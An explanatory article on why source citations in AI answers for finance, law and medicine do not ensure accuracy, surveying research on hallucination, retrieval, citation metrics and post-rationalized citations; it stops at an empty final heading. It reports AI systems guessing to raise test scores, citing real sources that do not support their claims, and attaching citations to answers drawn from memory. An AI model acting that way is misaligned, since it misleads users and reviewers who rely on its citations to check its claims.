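# Why citing sources does not by itself stop AI models from making false claims in finance and other specialist fields

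## What does a citation in an AI answer promise?

A citation in an AI answer is a marker, usually a bracketed number or a link, that ties a claim to a source that supposedly supports it. It gives the reader somewhere to check the claim but doesn't guarantee that the claim is true, even though AI systems for finance, law and medicine often attach one to each claim on that assumption. The source may not contain the claim, the system may not have used the source, and the claim may be false even when the source states it word for word.

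### Why a fluent answer can be false

A large language model is a program that writes text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, and repeats. It learns those probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next piece across a huge body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, but neither the training nor the writing involves looking up facts.

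Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models rarely get them wrong. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a small company's inventory balance in one quarter of 2019 probably doesn't either. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) considered using a model to sort statements, half of them valid and half random errors, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They proved that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, less two corrections that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. When no pattern separates valid statements from errors, the model sorts them badly and so must also make many errors when writing.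 In a simplified case, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training should teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The company's o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy even though it made far fewer errors.

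People in the field call such errors hallucinations but disagree about what the word covers. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues defined a hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how later work extended "source" to include general world knowledge. OpenAI uses the word for plausible but false statements. *HalluLens* (2025) instead reserves it for conflict with the user's input or the training data and treats factual error as a separate problem. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) defines an unqualified statement as a hallucination if it has no citation, or one too weak to corroborate it, even if the statement is true.

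The choice of definition changes the measured hallucination rate, so a rate means little without knowing which errors the study counted. For example, if a model faithfully copies a wrong revenue figure from the document it was given, that is a hallucination under OpenAI's definition but not under the 2023 survey's.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program fetches documents that match the question and adds their text to the model's input, typically with an instruction to rely on nothing else. The model itself doesn't change, but the text it continues now includes the passage with the figure. This helps most with recent facts because training data stop at a fixed date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out, so a model cannot have learned from a report published later.

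Retrieval does not force the model to follow the documents. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) found in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that irrelevant passages easily distracted the models they tested. In the preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend their argument about guessing to models that search. Standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also does not produce citations unless developers add a mechanism for them, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers.

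### How a source gets attached

The simplest way to add citations is to number the retrieved passages and ask the model to include the numbers in its answer. The model generates a marker such as "[3]" by the same next-word prediction as the rest of the sentence, and nothing guarantees that passage 3 is the right one to cite.

Alternatively, the model writes its answer first and a search finds sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested a simple version of this with GPT-3.5. The model answered from memory, and a program then cited, for each sentence, the closest match among 100 retrieved passages. On one set of questions, the answers were nearly as accurate as those written with passages in view (38.3% against 40.4%), but the citations fully supported only 26.7% of sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model had the passages in view. The model often wrote correct sentences that resembled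 none of the passages.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing the answer first and adding citations afterwards for high-stakes work. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited, compared with 75% and 74% for citing afterwards. The most elaborate version of citing afterwards retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies each citation before attaching it, which probably accounts for much of the difference in coverage. Human reviewers found citations that were invented or lay outside the reference collection in 37% of cases for citing afterwards and 41% for citing while writing. These rates are alarming, but they are poor estimates of what a current commercial product does, because nearly all the tests used Llama 3.1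 8B, a small model, and the averages include set-ups with no retrieval.

A third approach selects the evidence before writing the answer. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model copies relevant snippets from the documents, groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group. A program discards any snippet it cannot find in the documents, so the quoted text is certain to exist. Human judges found that the snippets fully supported 94.4% of sentences in answers to questions, compared with 87.6% when the model cited whole documents as it wrote. In summaries of several documents, the snippet method did worse, at 79.9% compared with 89.3%, because the model tended to add details from the text around its snippets.

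### Four questions about a cited claim

The finance examples use a few terms. US public companies file a 10-K, an annual report with audited accounts, and a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. A line item is one row of a financial statement, such as revenue or inventory. Every figure belongs to a reporting period, which is a span of time for revenue and a single date for a balance such as cash. Companies also file their figures in a machine-readable format called XBRL. An XBRL fact is one number tagged with its accounting concept, period and unit, such as revenue, fiscal 2025 and US dollars. The company also declares, in a part of the XBRL filing called the calculation linkbase, which items add up to which totals and with what sign. For example, gross profit equals revenue minus cost of revenue.

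Suppose an assistant writes that an imaginary company, Harrow Tools, had revenue of $500 million in fiscal 2025, and cites page 41 of the company's 10-K. A reader can ask four questions about this citation.

- Does the source exist? Perhaps the 10-K ends at page 38. The figure may still be right, but a missing page can neither support it nor have influenced the model.
- Does the source support the claim? Perhaps page 41 gives only a growth rate, which the model correctly applied to the previous year's revenue from another page. The claim is true and the model did use page 41, but nobody could confirm $500 million from that page.
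- Did the model use the source? Perhaps the figure is on page 41, but the model reproduced it from a press release in its training data and a second search found the page later.
- Is the claim true? Perhaps the model copied $500 million from page 41, and Harrow later admitted to booking sales too early and restated the figure as $460 million.

Most research on citations measures the second property, citation support. Citation faithfulness is stricter because the passage must not only support the statement but also have influenced the model in producing it. A model that settles on an answer and then finds a source to fit it, which researchers call post-rationalization, can give a citation that is supportive but not faithful. Even a statement that meets both standards can be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date.

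### How researchers measure support

The usual standard for whether a source supports a statement predates current chatbots. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources. The system supplies a statement *s* and some part *P* of a body of documents, and the statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". The judge must first use the context to fill in what the statement leaves out. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, for example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and the source must support that full sentence.

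The test deliberately leaves out factuality, so Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. They do allow a statement to follow from the source by reasoning, including arithmetic, but this can be difficult to judge. In one of their examples, a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the statement is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a judge also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the theatrical edition. Financial totals raise the same difficulty because a judge has to know the accounting rules behind them.

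Gao and colleagues automated the test in their 2023 benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). In place of the human judge it uses an entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another. ALCE reports two scores:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.
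- Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence without it.

Here is the count for an answer of four sentences:

| Sentence | Cites | Entailment model's verdict | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
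| 1 | A | A entails the sentence | 1 | A: 1 |
| 2 | B, C, D | C and D entail it together but not separately; B contributes nothing | 1 | B: 0, C: 1, D: 1 |
| 3 | E | E does not entail it | 0 | E: 0 |
| 4 | none | nothing to check | 0 | none |

Recall is two sentences out of four, or 50%. Precision is three citations out of five, or 60%.

Neither score depends on whether the answer is right. ALCE measures correctness separately, and it can fall while citation scores rise. On a set of "why" and "how" questions, GPT-3.5 scored 18.6% for correctness and 15.5% for citation recall when it answered from memory and citations were added later. When it answered from retrieved passages, its correctness was 12.0% and its citation recall was 51.1%. Gao and colleagues also found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer and citing it.

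### When a source supports half a sentence

Human judges usually grade a citation as giving full, partial or no support. Full support means that the source backs every detail of the statement. Partial support means that it backs some details, while others lack support or conflict with it. No support means that it backs none. In an example of partial support from *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot states that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island and that the island lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page backs the claim about humidity but doesn't give the island's location.

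Researchers tested seven automatic checkers on 12,681 human-graded pairs of statement and citation from AI search engines. The best overall was AutoAIS, an entailment model of the kind ALCE uses. Each score amounts to the percentage chance that a checker ranks a better-supported pair above a worse-supported one, so 50 is no better than a coin toss. AutoAIS scored 92.65 at telling full support from none, 82.31 for full from partial, and only 74.21 for partial from none.

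AutoAIS can output only "faithful" or "unfaithful", and neither is correct for a half-supported sentence, so Zhang and colleagues had to use its probability of answering "faithful" as a makeshift scale. ALCE has the same problem. If one passage fully supports a sentence and a second supports half of it, a human judge gives the second some credit, while ALCE's rule marks it irrelevant.

Newer methods address this in two ways. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes ALiiCE, which splits an answer into atomic claims, single statements that can be checked alone, so the humidity and the location get separate verdicts. Other methods replace the entailment model with a general language model. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) concludes that such judges usually agree with people best, but the choice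 of model matters a great deal. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the checker study, reports that grades from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had a correlation of at most 0.18 with human grades on any of three standard measures.

How much partial support matters depends on what is missing. In tests by Slobodkin and colleagues, about 42% of the sentences that judges marked unsupported had partial support, and the rest of the evidence was often in the same sentence of the source or the next one, which makes the gap a minor nuisance. A page that confirms an amount but not its period is a more serious problem, because filings show the same line item for several periods side by side and the model may have picked the wrong one.

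### The case for citing

Citations are still useful because they show a sceptical reader where to start checking, so the reader doesn't have to research an answer from scratch. Precise citations also save time. Slobodkin and colleagues timed people as they checked whether sources supported a text. With snippets instead of whole documents, the average time fell from 47 seconds to 22 for summaries and from 59 to 35 for answers to questions. Whether readers check the sources, or simply trust an answer more because it has footnotes, is a separate question.

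Citations also let an organisation hold a system to a chosen set of documents. A bank can require a 10-K page reference for every figure in a draft and reject any figure without one. It could not enforce that rule on an answer written from memory. Such citations depend heavily on retrieval. In tests on FEVER by Saxena and colleagues, adding retrieval raised the correctness of citations written with the answer from 27% to 77%.

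## Do cited sources support the claims in law and medicine?

AI answers in law and medicine often cite sources that don't support their claims. Retrieval makes it far more likely that a cited source exists, but researchers who checked whether the sources supported the claims found failure rates from about one in six to well over half. Much of that spread comes from whether each team counted whole answers or single statements, and whole web pages or single quoted sentences.

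### Invented references

The most basic failure is citing a source that doesn't exist, which happens mainly when a model cites from memory. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine freely downloadable models write roughly 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. They looked up each reference in OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, and had another model search the web when the match was doubtful. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting verdicts and agreed with 93%.

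Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine models overall, gave the right title in 45.8% of its references and the right authors in 16.0% when asked for five at a time. When it was asked for fifteen, those rates fell to 40.2% and 13.1%, because accuracy dropped sharply after the first two references. All nine models are small, and a leading commercial model would probably get more references right.

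Web search helps, but models still get citation details wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references, with search switched on. This is easier than coming up with papers unaided. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Errors ranged from a single wrong number to the authors, title and journal of a different paper. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones, which suggests that the models relied on memory even when they could search.

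Rao and Callison-Burch then fetched the official record for each paper and had the model revise its reference to match. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%. Retrieval is most dependable when software copies the reference from the record without the model retyping it. Early AI search tools were much worse. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review found that some of the eight it tested fabricated links and that ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 news articles (Fortune, 2025).

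### Real cases that say something else

Legal research companies own databases of real cases, so they were well placed to eliminate invented references. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these promises between March and May 2024. They ran 202 questions through three commercial products built on retrieval, and through GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison. They registered the questions before testing so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the products failed. Eighty of the questions were general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote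 an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

Scorers with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They first marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal, and then looked at the citations of the correct ones. Suppose the answer is that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

- If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, the answer is grounded.
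- If it cites nothing, the answer is ungrounded.
- If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is misgrounded. The case is real and the statement is true, but the case doesn't support the statement.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted refusals and ungrounded answers, which cited no source for key claims, as incomplete. A second scorer, who hadn't seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

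| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4. But the last column makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it was, because it failed to give a complete answer to most of the questions. When it and the Westlaw product did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Longer answers are also more likely to be counted as hallucinations, since one false statement is enough. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

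These rates include plainly false answers, so they don't measure only citations that don't support the claim. The two overlap heavily, because many of the false statements were misreadings of the cited case. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had treated collateral handed to a lender as a return of part of the loan money, when the court had held the opposite. In a case about the online game Second Life, the tool said the court had recognised players' intellectual property, when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's Supreme Court struck it down.

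A lawyer who clicked on any of these citations would find a real case on the right subject. To spot the error, the lawyer would have to read far enough to see who was speaking and what the court decided. For that reason, Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases.

Better search would prevent only some of these hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI but 20% of those from Westlaw, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents but misread them. It also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case, leaving readers no source to check for the kind of claim most likely to be false. The citation may be missing because the software suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law.

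### How the vendors replied

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests and narrowed its claim, saying "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This claim is defensible if a hallucinated citation means a link to a document that doesn't exist. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could then link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in reply to every question and still count as free of hallucinations.

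Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and granted it after the first results came out. One of its executives appeared to use "hallucination" to mean only made-up cases, statutes and regulations, while another described hallucinations as plausible responses that are completely false.

The vendors could fairly object that the questions were deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail on the questions lawyers normally ask. But the rates do show that the tools still made false claims even with retrieval.

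### What has changed in law since 2024

The products in that test have since been replaced, as has GPT-4, on which the Westlaw tool appears to have run. Evidence on their successors is less direct. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority, reports that citation hallucinations did not decline consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. These are general chatbots, though, and a legal product with its own database should invent fewer cases.

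The same paper cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count shows that the problem persists, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a specialist Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

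A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same kind of error, saying that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. For example, a lawyer might ask whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case, but the lawyer would find on reading it that it doesn't support that answer.

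*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test than textual support. A source must be valid authority for the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and court, and at the relevant date and procedural stage. An overruled case can state a rule word for word and still fail this test, much as Harrow Tools' original 10-K gives a revenue figure that the company later restated. *When fluency outpaces provenance* similarly argues that a source of health information can support a claim and still be inadequate because it is out of date or concerns a different population.

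### Medical answers, by statement and by response

In medicine, researchers have measured support more directly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a program called SourceCheckup that tests whether the sources a model cites support its medical statements. They used it to evaluate seven models, with 800 common medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. A language model judged the pairs, and doctors' independent assessments supported the results.

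Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses made claims that their cited sources did not fully support, and some sources contradicted the response that cited them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses had at least one such statement.

The failure rate is higher per response than per statement because a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, a response with two statements would pass 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and one with five would pass 17% of the time. Slightly more than half of GPT-4o's responses passed. Unless its responses were very short, the unsupported statements must have clustered in some of them.

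Someone who wants to rely on an entire answer needs the rate per response, while an editor who checks statements one at a time needs the rate per statement. The legal figures above are per response, so the 30%, which is per statement, is not comparable with them.

GPT-4o is an old model now, but a recent test of a much more widely used system also found poor support for cited claims. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected its AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the search results. An automatic classifier compared each cited statement with the pages it cited. People also checked 100 of the statements, and the classifier agreed with them on 81. It was too strict in 16 of the 19 disagreements, so the researchers adjusted its results upwards.

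After that correction, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the pages it cited.

About 9% of the overviews cited nothing. The share was 17.6% for questions that the researchers classed as high risk, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones.

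Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Where the doctors had anticipated a particular inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate. Mistakes by the two automatic graders could have hidden a weak relationship between support and accuracy, but the result does not support treating good citations as a sign of a correct answer.

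### When the evidence is an exact quote

A system can quote the relevant passage next to each claim instead of citing a whole page. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models this way on 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave every model the same sections of four clinical guidelines and told it to attach a word-for-word quote to each claim. A program checked the quotes, allowing for small differences in formatting, and a language model that people had validated judged whether the quotes alone proved the claim.

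The figures below are percentages of each model's claims. The last column shows the percentage that had full support after the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes.

| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quote gives at least partial support | Quote gives full support | Full support after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
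| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted, but nearly two thirds of its claims went beyond what its quotes proved. Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the text it had been given. This is a much milder fault than making a claim with no basis, although a doctor in a hurry may not be able to tell the two apart. The small models often left out quotes or altered them, which is a more basic problem.

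These results are better than those for AI Overviews, but the task was easier. Another model had written the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were in the guidelines and the models being tested didn't have to search the open web. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether Google's model is worse than the others.

Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a small model for checking biomedical citations. Its developers ran it on 57,000 statement-source pairs from medical guidelines, and it predicted strong support for 24.4% and partial support for another 29.8%. Because these are a small model's predictions, they probably shouldn't be used as a human error rate, but a review of suspect cases confirmed 32 in which the cited article contradicted the guideline. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-4o both produced fewer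 supported claims than human experts.

### Right answers with the wrong location

Financial filings, like many legal and medical documents, are long PDFs full of tables. A citation to the whole document is little help, so the system has to point to the right paragraph or table. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models could do this, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. The PDFs averaged 41 pages and covered seven fields, including finance, law and medicine. The models received the pages as images or PDF files. For each part of an answer, they had to give the page and the coordinates of a box around the evidence.

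An automated process hid one paragraph, table or figure at a time and asked a strong model the question again. If the model could no longer answer, the hidden item counted as crucial evidence. Ma and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer without any document. Experts who audited 200 of the finished examples rated the quality of the evidence 4.91 out of 5.

Their main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy, gives a question one point or none. To earn the point, a response must pass two tests:

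- The answer must score at least 4 out of 5 against the reference answer.
- The evidence must either score at least 4 out of 5 for relevance or cover at least 60% of the crucial items. A box covers an item if the area they share is at least half of the total area they take up together.

For example, a correct answer with boxes around two of three crucial items passes. It fails with a box around only one, unless the judge finds that the evidence supports the answer anyway. A language model scored answers and relevance. On 200 samples, its average scores were within 0.16 points of those from human experts.

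| Model | Answer score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest answer score of the 20 models, but its strict score, which also requires correct citations, was 28 points lower. This gap isn't exactly the share of correct answers with bad citations, because only the answer score gives partial credit. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus had nearly equal answer scores, but their strict scores differed by more than 40 points.

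Imprecisely drawn boxes account for only 1% to 5% of failures, compared with 35% to 52% for citing the wrong page or the wrong item on the page. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, the Gemini 3 models found the right page in over 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58%. A wrong location may be a sign of post-rationalization, but the model may also have read the right table and been unable to give its location.

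There is good evidence that the second explanation accounts for part of the gap. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, reran 719 of the questions on six open models. They asked each model to quote its evidence instead of giving coordinates, then used separate software to find the quote on the page. The share of correct answers that lacked adequate evidence fell from 82–97% with coordinates to 39–65% with quotes, while the answers were about as good as before.

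Ma and colleagues also found that halving the number of pixels in the page images lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's answer score from 72.3 to 66.8 and its strict score from 22.5 to 11.8. Most of the open models received smaller page images because they can process less input at once, while GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models did not. The table therefore probably exaggerates how far behind the open models are.

Liu and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, so it's unclear how much quoting would help GPT-5.4. For a product built on an open model, it seems safer to have the model quote the table row and have software locate that row. Even then, more than a third of the correct answers in their main comparison lacked adequate evidence.

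## Did the model use the source it cites?

A model can write a figure from memory and then cite a page that happens to contain it. This looks the same as a figure copied from the page, so researchers have to alter the sources and rerun the model to tell the difference. On general-knowledge questions, small models wrote up to 16% of the tested claims from memory and usually attached a citation anyway. In a test with extracts from financial filings, stronger models almost never did this, but the researchers had given them exactly the facts they needed.

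### What makes a citation faithful

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document and that document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Germany?" and the model answers "Berlin". Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, while Document 2 states only that it has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from Document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already has the answer from training and cites Document 1 because it matches that answer, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. The model might also answer from memory and cite Document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, in which case the citation is both post-rationalized and wrong.

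Checking whether the source supports the answer would catch the nightlife citation. It can't distinguish between the other two cases, because the answer and the citation are the same in both. Wallat and colleagues think a model should label an answer from memory as such or leave the citation out.

For high-stakes work, Saxena and colleagues recommend having the model write its answer first and then find sources to cite. Citations added this way can't be faithful, because sources found after the answer was written can't have influenced it.

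### The planting test

When a model writes its citations along with the answer, they may or may not be faithful. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that a few stray words in an irrelevant passage shouldn't change which passage the model cites. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the company Cohere built to give cited answers from documents. The test has four steps:

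1. Give the model a question and five Wikipedia passages, and have it answer with citations.
2. Take a short phrase that the model cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and paste it onto the end of a different passage.
3. Ask the same question again with the altered passage included.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the model used the original phrase again. Because researchers altered the passages to try to induce unfaithful citations, the results don't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

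### What happens without the planted words

The original test had no control. The model would cite some passages anyway, and changing the passages might alter the citations even if the planted words have no effect. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore ran the test with and without the planted words. They call the difference between the two citation rates the attributable rate.

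The control, which leaves out the planted words, matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. On one dataset, the researchers had picked only such passages, so without the planted words the model cited the passage somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases. With the words planted, it did so in 58, or 84%. That 84% does not measure post-rationalization, though without the control it could be mistaken for a high rate of it. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the original claim, planting the words had an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Wallat and colleagues describe checking the citation for the same phrase, so their 55% may avoid the worst of this problem, but they ran no control to confirm it.

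For relevant passages that the models hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the models were set to give the same output every time. Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the rate for random passages, and the models cited an unaltered random passage for the claim in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The table gives the researchers' main results, which are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and relevant passages it hadn't cited. Each time, they added four consecutive words from the model's own answer to the passage.

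| Dataset | Source of passages | Citation moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

In one case, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

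In such cases, the model may have been following its instructions. It was instructed to answer from the passages, and the planted words really were in the cartoon passage. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but haven't checked by hand how often it applies. The explanation is weak in the Ledger case, because the four words don't name the role and a much better source was available. But even there, the model may have read the answer in the Ledger passage and then cited the wrong one. The test shows that a model can cite a passage because of stray words in it, but not that the answer came from memory.

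### Rewarding correct answers doesn't help

Developers often train search models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested three models trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers, and found that this training had not made their citations more faithful.

Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no statistically significant difference from the original on any dataset. R-Search was slightly worse on all four datasets, and significantly so on RAGTruth, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%. This makes sense because a model that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

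The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages and switched off its own searching, which was the purpose of the training. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, and the questions were general, with no financial data. The results are good evidence that the problem exists, but a bank can't use them to work out how often its own assistant has it.

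### How a model picks a citation

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it cite. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how each swap changed the model's likelihood of opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

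Many components together determine whether the model cites the document. An early layer marks a name that appears in both the document and the question, in this case "Uganda". Many components in the middle layers carry that signal forward, and later layers use it to determine whether the model cites the document. Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was the same in both. The values at the answer word were not among the strongest influences, which is surprising if the model cites a document because it took the answer from there.

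Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering and depend heavily on matching names. The Ledger case looks similar, since the cartoon summary also mentions Batman and the Joker. But Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't show that citing and answering are separate processes. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

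Adjusting these components changes how often the model cites. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, but strengthening them across the whole question set also slightly increased citations to irrelevant documents. Engineers probably can't fix the problem by adjusting one component. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a paper on factual recall, draws on earlier work to explain why such adjustments are unreliable. In that work, components that favoured the supplied text switched roles with those that favoured memory after a slight change in how much the text and memory conflicted.

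### Changing the answer in the source

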